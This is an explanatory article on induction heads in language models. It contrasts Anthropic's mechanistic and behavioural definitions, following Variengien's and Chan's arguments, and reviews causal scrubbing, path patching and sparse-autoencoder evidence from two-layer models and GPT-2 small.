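# Induction heads by definition and in practice: Variengien's argument and the evidence from GPT-2

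## What are the two definitions of an induction head, and why did Variengien say they were being confused?

An induction head is a part of a language model that continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, the induction head raises the probability the model gives to B coming next. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described induction heads in 2021, and in 2022 they argued that these heads might account for most of a language model's ability to use earlier text. Induction heads have since become a standard example in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained network runs.

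In 2023, after six months of interpretability research at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Alexandre Variengien wrote a post on the forum LessWrong called *Some common confusion about induction heads*. Variengien pointed out that Anthropic had defined the term in two ways, first as a mechanism inside very small models, and also as a head's behaviour on an artificial test, which researchers can apply to a model of any size. Variengien had talked to many people who did not realise that these definitions were different and wrongly believed that someone had worked out how induction heads operate in large language models. The post is a conceptual argument and reports no experiment of its own.

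### What an attention head does

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model considers it to come next. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each position in the text and add to it in a series of layers. Attention heads are the units in those layers that move information from earlier positions to the current one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers often study, has 144 attention heads.

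An attention head uses a query vector from the current position, and a key vector and a value vector from every position up to and including it. The larger the dot product of the query with a key, the more attention the head pays to that key's position, and the attention over all these positions adds up to 1. The values carry the information that the head moves to the current position. The head sums them, weighted by attention, and adds the result (after a further linear step) to the vector at the current position.

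### The definition by mechanism

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed transformers with at most two layers, which contained only attention heads. Ordinary transformers also have MLP layers, which process each position separately and hold about two thirds of the parameters. In a two-layer model, they found that one head in the first layer fed several heads in the second, which continued repeated patterns.

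Redwood Research's post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* illustrates the mechanism with a passage from the first Harry Potter book. The text begins "Mr. Dursley was the director of a firm" and stops two sentences later at "Mrs. Durs". The model's tokeniser splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so a good prediction for the next token is "ley".

A first-layer head, the previous-token head, attends from each token to the one before it. In the first "Dursley", it attends from "ley" to "urs" and adds to the vector for "ley" the information that the preceding token was "urs". When the model reaches the second "urs", a second-layer head, the induction head, forms its query from the identity of the current token. It forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at the first "ley" encodes that the preceding token was "urs". This key matches the query, so the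 induction head attends to the first "ley". The value at that position carries the identity of "ley", and the head's output raises the logit of "ley".

The trick is that the keys have moved along by one token. Write e(t) for the vector of a token t. The part of the attention score that does the work, from the current position i to an earlier position j, is then

score(i, j) = e(tᵢ)ᵀ W e(tⱼ₋₁)

where W is a matrix that the weights of the two heads jointly determine. If W gives large values when its two tokens are the same, the head attends from position i to whatever followed an earlier copy of the token at i. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of the earlier head enters the later one through its keys. A one-layer model cannot do it: before the first layer has run, nothing in the vector for "ley" records that it came after "urs". When the current token has no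 earlier copy, the induction head attends to the start of the text and contributes nothing.

The rule does not depend on which tokens A and B are. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the algorithm "content-agnostic" because it completes "Marie Curie" in the same way as "Harry Potter", and it works on strings of random tokens too. Elhage and colleagues checked their theory by repeating a random sequence three times, which they thought was probably the hardest test available, and saw the heads attend where the theory predicted. They also examined the weights and found that the matrices for matching and for copying had the strongly positive eigenvalues that the proposed algorithm requires.

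### The definition by behaviour

Less than three months later the same group turned to much larger models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, wrote that reading a mechanism out of the weights becomes much more complicated once a model is large and has MLP layers. They also conceded that their earlier paper had been "a bit vague" about what an induction head was: they had found a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and had named the cluster. They now chose to define induction heads by behaviour alone. An induction head is any head that does two things when the model reads a repeated sequence of random tokens:

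- Prefix matching: from a repeated token, the head attends to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. (The paper's formal wording garbles the order of the tokens, but the gloss beneath it is clear.)
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

This definition mentions no previous-token head, no keys and no layers.

Each property has its own score, which Olsson and colleagues averaged over ten examples. For prefix matching, they drew 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeated the sequence four times, and averaged the head's attention to the tokens that induction would pick out. For copying, they used 25 random tokens without repetition. They computed the head's direct effect on the logits, took the share of the increase that went to the attended token, and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1. The copying score therefore measures whether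 a head copies whatever it attends to, without requiring a repeated pattern.

Later researchers vary the test procedure. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of one circuit in GPT-2 small, used 100 random tokens followed by an exact copy. If the positions are numbered 1 to 200, position 130 holds the same token as position 30, and the token that followed the earlier occurrence is at position 31. In general, the target for position i in the second half is position i − 99. As an invented example, a head might put 0.9 of its attention from position 130 on position 31, 0.6 from position 131 on position 32, and 0.75 from position 132 on position 33. Its prefix-matching score is its average attention to the target over all 100 positions in the second half, say 0.75. A head that spread its attention evenly over every position available to it would score about 0.007. If the example head's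 output at position 130 also raises the logit of the token at position 31 by 2 and leaves the average logit unchanged, the head passes the copying test too and is a behavioural induction head.

Induction is easier to distinguish from other behavior on random tokens than on ordinary text. In English, a head might attend from "James" to an earlier "Bond" because the two words often go together in the training data, and a researcher could mistake this for induction. Olsson and colleagues wanted to exclude such heads, which copy earlier tokens that would plausibly come next whether or not the pattern has already occurred. In a random sequence, no token makes any other more likely, and once the sequence starts to repeat, almost nothing except induction helps to predict it. Other researchers adopted the method. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024), which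 compares attention heads with models of human recall, says repeated random tokens are used partly to avoid normal token statistics, and describes their use as a widely acknowledged way to define induction heads.

The scores form a continuum, though Olsson and colleagues saw a clear group of heads well above chance. Variengien thought Anthropic had kept the definition continuous on purpose, so that a high score would be a starting point for investigating a head.

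### Variengien's argument

Variengien called heads that fit the 2021 account mechanistic induction heads, and heads that pass the random-token test behavioural induction heads. A mechanistic induction head will also pass the test. The post consists of three reasons not to infer that a head is mechanistic because it passes the test.

The two-head mechanism is only the minimal way to do induction. Elhage and colleagues had noted that other two-layer models develop a first-layer head that attends a little further back, presumably so that later heads can match more than one token. This long-prefix induction predicts B only when both X and A match, which is more reliable than matching A alone when A is a common word.

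A model can also produce this behavior without a previous-token head. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* calls this alternative pointer arithmetic. At the second "urs", a first head attends to the first "urs" and copies its position in the text. A second head adds one to that position, uses the result as its query, and so attends to "ley". This works in models, such as GPT-2, whose vectors contain each token's absolute position. The second head attends from "urs" to "ley" and raises the same logit, as in the mechanism that uses a previous-token head. Both mechanisms would get the same score on the random-token test, so a researcher cannot tell from a high score which one the model has learned.

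Variengien also pointed out that the two definitions rest on different evidence. The evidence for the mechanism is an analysis of weights and computational paths in two-layer toy models. The evidence for the behaviour is a set of attention patterns and outputs on one artificial kind of input. Variengien objected to introductions that switch from one definition to the other without saying so. Writers first explain that induction heads are a circuit of two heads, which is true of the toy models, and then say that induction heads matter because they may account for most in-context learning. But Olsson and colleagues suggested this about heads they had identified by behaviour, and by in-context learning they meant the fall in a model's prediction error from early to late tokens of a text. A reader who combines these claims will conclude that a known two-head circuit explains in-context learning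 in large models. Variengien called this a "drift in the concept", and thought it far too optimistic to explain a head in layer 28 of a ten-billion-parameter model from its activity on random tokens.

Some papers published since Variengien's post still confuse the two definitions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits Olsson and colleagues with discovering induction heads, then defines them "formally" as a circuit of at least two heads, typically joined by K-composition. That definition describes the 2021 mechanism, but the citation is to the 2022 paper. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) computes prefix-matching scores on random sequences of text and speech tokens as a proxy for "mechanistically identifying" induction heads, although the score contains no information about mechanism. Other writers are more careful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a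 survey, says that the two-head circuit is sufficient for induction, but makes this claim only about the small two-layer model. Nanda's glossary uses "induction head" for the behaviour and "induction circuit" for the two-head mechanism.

In a footnote to the layer-28 remark, Variengien conceded that the Anthropic papers do not claim this, and that the post sharpened the tension between the definitions on purpose. The concession is fair to the 2022 paper. Olsson and colleagues said openly that they were defining induction heads by behaviour, set out to show that the behaviour coincided with the mechanism in small models, and described their evidence on large ones as mainly correlational. But Elhage and colleagues, who discovered the mechanism, had told readers in 2021 that it carried over to large models. In the closing discussion of their paper, they wrote that large models form many induction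 heads, and that the basic building block of these is K-composition with a previous-token head, "just as we saw here". They announced this as a result to come, but the 2022 paper tested for behaviour instead.

Variengien's remaining point is that a head's behaviour on random tokens is weak evidence of its behaviour in general. Interpretability researchers already accept this about single neurons, which can respond to several unrelated things, some of which never occur in a narrow set of examples. Variengien suspected that some heads do complicated work on natural text, using grammar, topic and meaning, and that they fall back to induction on random tokens because it is still useful when those cues are missing. If this is right, a high score on the test shows what a head does without those cues.

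*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), which Anthropic published two months after the behavioural definition, had already remarked in passing that in practice the definition also covers heads with more complex behaviours. Olsson and colleagues had themselves shown heads that pass the test and also attend to the word a translation needs next when a text contains the same sentence in several languages. Variengien cited these translation heads, along with four heads in GPT-2 small that pass the test but play two different roles in a larger circuit.

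The translation heads, however, support a milder conclusion than the fallback hypothesis. Nanda guesses that they match words by meaning, using a representation that several languages share. A word has the same meaning as itself, so an exact repetition is the best match, and a translation head passes the random-token test without changing what it does. If that is right, the test correctly detects that the head looks up an earlier match and copies what came next, but it doesn't show how loose the match can be. In *HeadVis*, an Anthropic tool for inspecting attention heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found similarly loose matching in Claude Haiku 3.5, where a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It matches by sound, then copies the line break as a literal induction head would. They compute their induction score on ordinary text instead of random strings, but note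 that it still misses such fuzzy induction because it counts only identical tokens.

How much the random-token test reveals therefore depends on the head. Its description is incomplete if the head does a looser form of induction on real text, and misleading if the head's ordinary work has nothing to do with repetition. The translation heads are not evidence that heads of the second kind exist. Variengien also raised the possibility that some heads may do important work with context but never fall back to induction, and the test would miss these.

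### Chan's case for each kind of definition

Variengien's post expanded on an earlier one by Lawrence Chan, who had used induction heads as an example of a wider confusion between behavioural and mechanistic definitions in discussions of AI safety. A behavioural definition sorts things by what they observably do, and a mechanistic definition sorts them by how they work inside. Chan too kept meeting people who mixed up the two definitions of induction heads and so thought that researchers understood the insides of large language models much better than they do.

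Chan did not think either kind of definition was better. Behavioural definitions are easier to check, because anyone with access to a model can run a test on it, whereas confirming a mechanism in a large model may require advances in interpretability that nobody has made yet. Behavioural definitions also work when people misunderstand the mechanism. People who believed that burning released a substance called phlogiston could still identify fire as something hot and glowing, and that description still held after chemists abandoned the theory. And sometimes the behaviour is what matters, as when an AI system seizes power, regardless of what happened inside it.

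The argument for mechanistic definitions is that a correct one lets researchers predict more. If they know that a head works by the two-head mechanism, they can predict what should happen when they disable the previous-token head, or how the head will behave on somewhat different text. A score on random tokens supports neither prediction, because the head may also be running other heuristics. Chan also thought a shared mechanism is better evidence than similar behavior that a category is real, since things that behave alike can have little else in common.

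Even Chan and Variengien defined the mechanism differently. Chan counted any head that copies using composition through its queries or keys, which includes heads that use pointer arithmetic. Variengien used the term only for an induction head paired with a previous-token head. The narrower definition makes more precise predictions and is easier to refute. A mechanistic definition can be wrong, as defining fire by phlogiston was. Variengien already doubted that the two-head account was complete for the two-layer models it came from, because Redwood's researchers had found those heads using many more paths than the account includes.

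## Does the two-head mechanism explain these heads even in a small model?

Researchers at Redwood Research tested the two-head mechanism on a two-layer model, and it accounted for only about a third of what the induction heads contributed to the model's predictions. The mechanism is one of the two definitions that *Some common confusion about induction heads* distinguishes, and it comes from toy models, so it ought to fit small models best.

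The model had eight attention heads in each layer and no MLP layers. The researchers identified heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and head 0.0 as the previous-token head by their attention patterns. The model uses a token's position in queries and keys but not in values, so no head can copy a position from one token to another, which rules out pointer arithmetic.

### What causal scrubbing found

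Redwood's method, causal scrubbing, tests a claim about which information matters to a part of a model. Suppose the claim is that an induction head's query depends only on the current token. The researchers keep that token's contribution and replace the query's other inputs with what the model computes on a randomly chosen text. If the claim is right, the model should predict as well as before. They measure this by the loss (lower is better), which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

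The researchers ran the model on web text but scored its predictions only after tokens where induction tends to help. They chose these tokens by comparing two simple predictors. The first used only how often token B follows token A in general. The second started from the same statistic, then raised the probability of B for each earlier A in the text that was followed by B, and lowered it for each earlier A that was followed by something else. They included token A if the second predictor did better after it on average. The filter depended only on the current token, so the test set still included places where induction gives the wrong answer. But the filter favoured the mechanism, because their hypotheses recovered less of the loss when they scored all tokens.

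On the filtered set, the intact model had a loss of 0.160. Feeding the two induction heads a different text raised the loss to 0.213. The researchers scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 difference it recovered.

Under the simple mechanism, the value comes straight from the attended token, the query comes straight from the current token, and the key comes only from the previous-token head, which always looks one token back. Tested separately, these three claims recovered 90%, 51% and 79%, respectively. Tested together, they recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then loosened the hypothesis in steps.

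| What the induction heads may use | Values | Queries | Keys | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mechanism | 90% | 51% | 79% | 35% |
| The same tokens, through any first-layer head | 97% | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 97% | 87% | 91% | 76% |
| Also four first-layer heads run unaltered, for queries and keys | 97% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| A more specific account of three of those heads, for queries only | 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% |

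The first refinement added 27 points without including any more tokens. First-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which adds a transformed copy of that token to its own vector. The induction heads use these copies as well as the original. Heads other than 0.0 can also carry the preceding token forward. The researchers allowed all of these routes but still took the first-layer attention patterns from the other text.

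The second refinement let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens. One likely use is matching longer sequences. In the Harry Potter passage, for example, both "D" and "urs" occur before the first "ley" and again at the end. But the three tokens on the key side include "ley" itself, so a head could also favour some continuations over others regardless of what came before them. The 76% figure doesn't distinguish between these two uses.

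The third refinement dealt with first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token. At the last "Democratic" in one passage, head 0.2 also attended to all the earlier ones. Each copy supplies the same value, so the output is the same as if the head had attended only to the current token. But giving the head an attention pattern from another text makes it attend to unrelated tokens, which spoils the result. Letting three such heads and the previous-token head run normally recovered 91%, but this version explains little about what those heads do. A more specific version, which treats the three heads as if they always attended to the current token, recovered 86%. A further version recovered 89% by allowing for some quirks of head 0.0, which in "I've" skips the apostrophe and attends to "I".

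I think one critic of the 2021 paper read too much into the 35% when they wrote that the idealised algorithm "isn't much of what those heads are actually doing". Nearly half of the gap between 35% and 91% closes once the same tokens can reach the induction heads by more routes, and the refined heads still find an earlier match and copy what followed it. Some of Anthropic's authors had also guessed the result roughly right when Redwood's researchers asked them beforehand.

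It is also unclear how good or bad these percentages are. One of the researchers behind the work later regretted assuming they knew, and could not say whether such scores meant an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with minor factors missing. A score of 95% would have inclined them to think the explanation was basically correct. They proposed judging explanations by their use instead, for example by whether an explanation helps someone construct inputs that make the model fail.

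### Path patching and "parroting"

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) tested the mechanism on ordinary web text without filtering the tokens. The researchers also worked at Redwood, and their model had the same design, with its three important heads numbered the same way. Path patching is a simpler relative of causal scrubbing. Researchers list which paths from the input tokens to the output they think matter, then feed the real text through those paths and another text through all the others.

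The simple mechanism explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Adding routes from the relevant tokens through other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%, and allowing a match of up to three tokens raised it to 55.2%. Unlike the version in Redwood's earlier study, this one did not let the key depend on the candidate token.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual tokens in an article about the musician Jon Batiste to find what was missing. The restricted model tended to do worse than the original on tokens such as "Bat" and "Newport" when they had already appeared in the article. The researchers proposed that head 1.5 does induction and also "parrots". When parroting, it attends to earlier tokens according to how likely each is to recur, whether or not the text before that token matches the current text, and raises their logits. This is a sensible heuristic because an article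 that has mentioned Newport once will probably mention it again.

They tested their three-token hypothesis on two subsets of the data. It left about 24% of the effect unexplained where induction helps, and about 54% where copying any earlier token helps, whether by induction or not. Head 1.5 also attended to particular tokens regardless of context. When they let its key depend on the candidate token, the explained share rose from 55.2% to 73.5%. Some of that gain may not come from parroting, because the new path would also let the head prefer certain candidates when the preceding text does match.

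These percentages cannot be compared directly with Redwood's earlier ones, so the 73.5% score under path patching doesn't mean that the explanation is worse than the one that scored 91%. The earlier study scored only tokens chosen because induction tends to help after them, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored every token. The hypotheses also differed, because the earlier study's test of the simple mechanism replaced the previous-token head's attention pattern, which path patching left intact.

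The metrics also differ in how they count errors. Causal scrubbing compared average losses, so a lower loss on one token could offset a higher loss on another. In the Batiste article, for example, the original model saw "Newport Folk" and predicted "Folk" again at the next "Newport", but the text continued with "Jazz". The restricted model was worse at induction and therefore did better on "Jazz". Comparing averages counts this in the hypothesis's favour, even though the restricted model failed to reproduce the original's behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues averaged the absolute difference in loss on each token, so this mismatch counts as an error.

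For example, suppose the original model has a loss of 1 on each of two tokens, and removing the induction heads' real input raises both losses to 2. A hypothesis that gives losses of 0.5 and 1.5 has the same average loss as the original model, so it scores 100% on the first metric. Its average error is 0.5, compared with 1 when the real input is removed, so it scores 50% on the second. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives real examples of such cancellation making a false hypothesis appear to recover the full loss. It also warns that causal scrubbing cannot show whether a hypothesis is specific enough. Both problems are reasons for more caution about the 91% than the 35%, since cancellation can make a hypothesis look better than it is.

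The absolute metric shows only whether the chosen paths are sufficient to reproduce the model's loss on this kind of text, and a sufficient set can leave out other paths that have the same effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make no claim about other kinds of text, and they leave open the possibility that the heads also behave in other ways.

### Olah's defence of induction heads

Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's 2021 project, defended induction heads in a forum discussion about whether studying a model on a narrow set of texts is misleading. Olah thought it often is. In Anthropic's early days he had studied language models only on arithmetic and found what looked like interesting partial explanations, but on the full range of text the same components were often mainly doing other things. Another researcher pointed to the causal scrubbing results and asked whether the 2021 account of induction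 heads had the same weakness, since those heads also do an unknown amount of work that isn't induction.

Olah moderately disagreed. He thought most induction heads were "at least primarily induction heads", and that the scrubbing results refined the description of what they do without showing that they do many unrelated things. He compared this to a neuron that researchers call a golden retriever detector but that actually responds to floppy ears on several breeds of dog. The researchers were wrong about which feature the neuron detects, but it still detects a single feature.

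He also said that the refinements were unsurprising, since the 2021 paper had allowed for longer matches. The paper had introduced induction heads as a kind of copying head, so some general copying was to be expected. Olah had chosen the two-layer model because it was the simplest case he could find of heads working together, and he did not regard it as representative of induction heads in general.

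Finally, he argued that a head can be worth studying even if it has more than one job. If its other jobs are small, they will interfere only mildly with an analysis of its main one, and researchers can still learn in general what the head does. It would be much worse if a neuron that seemed to detect multiples of seven turned out to respond more strongly to something else on ordinary text. He thought it entirely possible that induction heads have a strong main function and some weaker ones, and noted that this is hard to distinguish from having a single function.

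I find the argument about refinement persuasive, but Olah's claim that the heads are primarily induction heads needs a different kind of evidence. He based it on looking at what heads did on many random examples from the dataset, though he said he had not done this rigorously. His observations are still better evidence on this point than the random-token test, because they concern the text that models normally process.

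Olah also admitted that a software bug had led the authors to misunderstand the induction heads in their two-layer model, and the 2021 paper now carries a correction. Elhage and colleagues had used the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, to measure how strongly each second-layer head uses the output of each first-layer head. To save time, they had written their code to multiply the matrices in a different order, which preserves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues but can change the Frobenius norm.

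The faulty calculation happened to respond strongly to the connection between a previous-token head and an induction head and to filter out other kinds of connection, so it made the model look more like the simple mechanism than it was. In the corrected diagram, the only one the bug affected, the previous-token head matters as much as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. This agrees with Redwood's finding, in a different model, that the heads use more than one preceding token.

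Induction heads vary similarly in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much larger language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Saanum (2025) studied them in contexts where the current token had already occurred several times, followed by different tokens. Some heads favored the most recent of these following tokens, others the first, and some also used the tokens before the earlier copy. The simple rule of attending to whatever followed an earlier copy doesn't determine which copy to choose.

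### Is the mechanism incomplete, or do the heads have other jobs?

The researcher debating Olah eventually conceded that the scrubbing results were probably not about the question they had been discussing. The results show that the simple mechanism is incomplete, because the induction heads use more routes and more tokens than it includes. They don't show what else the heads do, because a hypothesis that lets a head use some input recovers the loss whether the head uses that input for a better match or for a separate task.

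Parroting is more direct evidence of another function, because head 1.5 appears to copy tokens even where there is no match. The two functions are related, though, since the head still raises the logit of the token it attends to and only the way it selects that token differs. This fits Olah's description of induction heads as copying heads. Whether head 1.5 is primarily an induction head depends on how much of its copying on ordinary text follows a match. The 18-point gain from the extra path doesn't show how much, because it measures the effect on loss and may include more than parroting.

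## Which GPT-2 heads pass the random-token test, and what do they do on ordinary text?

The best-studied heads in GPT-2 small that pass the random-token test also do induction on ordinary text. However, they need matches of different lengths, and at least one, head 9.9, mainly copies names. Other heads depend on distant context but score low on the test, and nobody has established whether they do anything like induction.

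### Four heads in one circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild*, which Variengien co-wrote, explains how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

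The researchers traced this to a circuit of 26 heads, which finds the name that occurs twice and predicts the other one:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", while heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the token after it, "went".
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and collect what the earlier heads wrote there.
3. Name movers, which include 9.6 and 9.9, use this information to avoid "John". They attend to "Mary" and copy it.

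On repeated random tokens, heads 5.5 and 6.9 had two of the five highest prefix-matching scores in the model and were among the 20 heads that contributed most to predicting the next token. Variengien added in *Some common confusion about induction heads* that 9.6 and 9.9 are in the top 10% on both measures too, so all four are behavioural induction heads.

Using path patching, the researchers found that the keys of heads 5.5 and 6.9 at "went" depend on heads 4.11 and 2.2, which have the two highest previous-token scores on random tokens. Pointer arithmetic would also require earlier heads to affect the queries at the second "John", but the researchers looked for such heads and found no significant effect. On these sentences, 5.5 and 6.9 seem to use something close to the two-head mechanism, although the researchers did not check the weights as Elhage and colleagues had done.

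The circuit uses 5.5 and 6.9 to find where "John" occurred before, which it needs to know to predict "Mary" four tokens after the second "John". Ordinary induction at the second "John" would instead predict "went" as the next token. To test this, the researchers replaced the output of the induction heads and duplicate-token heads with their output on altered sentences. Changing the position information reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its positions had less than 8% of that effect.

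This result covers both groups of heads together, but a separate experiment shows that 5.5 and 6.9 each matter. The circuit also contains two weaker induction heads, 5.8 and 5.9. With 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9 already removed, removing 5.5 cut the circuit's logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97, and with 5.5, 5.8 and 5.9 removed, removing 6.9 cut it from 1.46 to 0.97.

The researchers did not work out what the position information was. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that it was mainly whether the repeated name came before or after "and". They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing.

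They then checked the finding without the autoencoder, by replacing the attention output of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with output from other sentences. In one test they changed all the names and added filler text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name's order relative to "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, compared with setting the output to zero. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved just 43%.

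Ordinary induction could supply this information. If a sentence begins "When John and Mary", the token after the first "John" is "and", so an induction head at the second "John" attends to that "and". Variengien cited 5.5 and 6.9 as heads that can behave differently on natural text than on random tokens. But they appear to do the same lookup in both cases, while later heads use the result differently.

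The name movers are a better example. The final "to" in the Mary and John sentence has an earlier copy in "went to the store", so an induction head should attend to "the". The name movers instead attend mostly to the right name, with an average attention of 0.59 across the dataset. Kissane and colleagues looked at a wider range of text and described head 9.9 as copying, "usually names, with some induction". Labelling 9.9 an induction head because of its score would leave out most of this behaviour. Head 9.9 also best fits Variengien's fallback hypothesis.

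### Heads that depend on context but score low

A reader of *Some common confusion about induction heads* asked whether some heads might do something like induction but not respond to random tokens. Variengien did not have a confident answer, but described a related experiment in the comments. For one head at a time, researchers replaced the distant part of its input with text from an unrelated document and measured how much the model's loss rose. Some heads in GPT-2 small depended heavily on the distant text even though they scored low on the random-token test.

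Variengien did not name these heads or give any numbers in the comment, and said it was unclear what they were doing. Variengien expected the result to be public soon, but it seems never to have been published. The finding means that the test misses some heads that use context, but these aren't necessarily induction heads, because a head can use distant text in many other ways.

One such use is keeping track of the topic. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) examines the passages where the output of head 9.8 was most unusual for the tokens involved. In a passage about Trump's chief of staff, the head's output pointed towards "Trump", "Ivanka" and "Melania". In another, about a basketball player's rookie year, it pointed towards "NBA" and "Raptors".

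Head 8.3 is closer to induction. One of its most unusual outputs came on a text containing "There will be good days" and then "There will be miraculous days". At the second "be", the head put 0.87 of its attention on the earlier "days" and favoured words like "ones" and "those". A literal induction head would have attended to "good". Adler and colleagues describe head 8.3 as tracking parallel and enumerated phrases, a looser way of continuing a pattern. But this reading rests on a few extreme examples, and nobody knows whether 8.3 or 9.8 is among the heads in Variengien's experiment.

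Random tokens also hide the function of head 0.10 in the indirect object circuit, although this head detects duplicate tokens rather than doing induction. *Interpretability in the Wild* scored every head on how much it attends from a repeated random token to the earlier copy, and head 0.10 did not stand out. The paper found that on web text, the head mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier occurrence. Few random tokens are names, so an average over random tokens hides this behavior. Kissane and colleagues suspected that some heads similarly do induction only for certain tokens and therefore fail the random-token test.

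### Heads 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9 on ordinary text

Kissane and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the attention output of each layer of GPT-2 small, using web text. For each head, they took the ten features that relied on it most and looked at the passages that activated them. All ten features for head 6.9 were induction features, which activate when a particular token would come next by induction. This is good evidence for the random-token test, since a head it identified from meaningless sequences turned out to do the same thing on real text.

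However, none of those ten features reflects what head 6.9 does in the indirect object circuit, so a head's top features can leave out behavior that matters on particular kinds of text.

Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads in the same layer, and at first they look redundant. But the top features of 5.1 tended to activate only when at least two tokens in a row matched, so the researchers suspected that 5.1 specialises in long-prefix induction. They tested this in several ways that did not use the autoencoder:

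- On random tokens, 5.1 had an induction score below 0.3 when only one token matched, and above 0.7 when the match was long. Head 5.5 already scored 0.7 with one token.
- They found real examples of long matches in the training data and replaced one token so that only a single token still matched. The average score of 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 still scored 0.43.
- They took a random sample of training text and kept the places where a head put substantial attention on something other than the start of the text. In those places, 5.1 was mostly doing long-prefix induction and 5.5 was mostly doing induction with a one-token match.

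The last result is the most direct evidence about ordinary text because it starts from what the heads attend to, rather than only from places where induction is possible. It gives less evidence about the rest of the time, when the heads attend mainly to the start of the text or spread their attention thinly.

The standard random-token test does not distinguish between the two heads. When an exact copy follows the original sequence, only the first token of the copy has a match just one token long. By the tenth token, the match is ten tokens long, so a head that needs a long match does well almost everywhere. Head 5.1 therefore passes the test even though the minimal single-token matching mechanism does not describe it. This confirms the first of Variengien's three reasons for caution in a full language model.

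The difference probably also explains why the indirect object circuit includes 5.5 but not 5.1. In indirect object sentences, only the name itself matches. The first "John" follows "and" and the second follows a comma, so a head that needs two matching tokens has no match to attend to.

### Is induction only a fallback for these heads?

Adler and colleagues measured each head's average attention from one token type to another (from "October" to "was", for example) and what the head usually copies from each type. They used these averages to predict the head's output on a particular text, then compared the prediction with the real output. They measured the deviation as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two, which is zero when both point in the same direction.

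On ordinary text, the induction heads' deviations were in the bottom third of all heads. The researchers attribute this to natural text rarely containing the repetition these heads respond to. When they gave the model passages of web text followed by an exact copy, heads 5.1, 7.2, 7.10 and 6.9 had the four largest increases of any heads, between 0.48 and 0.64.

On ordinary text, the output of these four heads is fairly predictable until something repeats. This counts against the fallback hypothesis for these heads, because if they did complicated work with context and used induction only as a last resort, their output should often be far from their average behaviour.

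It is weak evidence, though, because the measure misses a lot of what GPT-2 small does with context. Averaged over all heads, the deviation was 0.29 both on ordinary text and on random tokens without repetition. Yet shuffling the context of the ordinary text raised the loss by 2.53, so the model was clearly using that context. The ranking also depends on how the deviations are averaged. When the researchers averaged within each token type first, so that common tokens did not dominate, known induction heads ranked near the top.

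### How many heads do more than one job?

Kissane and colleagues inspected the top ten features of each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small and found only 14 heads whose features were all closely related. They concluded that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic. The 90% includes eight heads with only one or two exceptions among their ten features, and four that seemed to have exactly two functions. The other 118 heads, 82% of the total, had more varied features.

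The researchers confirmed one case by ablation. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed by "Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. They built a dataset for each task and removed each head in layer 10 in turn. On both tasks, removing 10.2 raised the loss more than removing any other head in the layer.

The 90% figure is a rough estimate because the researchers looked at only ten features per head, ranked by an imperfect measure of how much each head contributes. They called the figure a lower bound, since a head with ten related features could have other roles that appear further down the list. But they were strict about what counted as related, which pushes the figure up. For example, they counted head 5.10 as polysemantic because its features respond to several unrelated topics, though they noted it could also be called a general context head.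 The method also leaves out features that several heads produce together.

The 14 exceptions included the induction heads 6.9, 7.10, and 7.2, which the researchers labelled as doing "non-standard induction". Even if most heads in GPT-2 small do several jobs, a typical induction head may not. The result fits Olah's view that most induction heads are primarily induction heads, although the 14 also included head 9.9, whose main job is copying names.

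### What a label in a circuit needs

A high score on the random-token test shows that a head can find an exact match and raise the logit of the token that followed it. To call the head an induction head in a particular circuit, researchers also need to know whether it does this on the text in question and whether the circuit depends on it. A low score rules out little, because the head may rely on looser matches or respond only to certain tokens.

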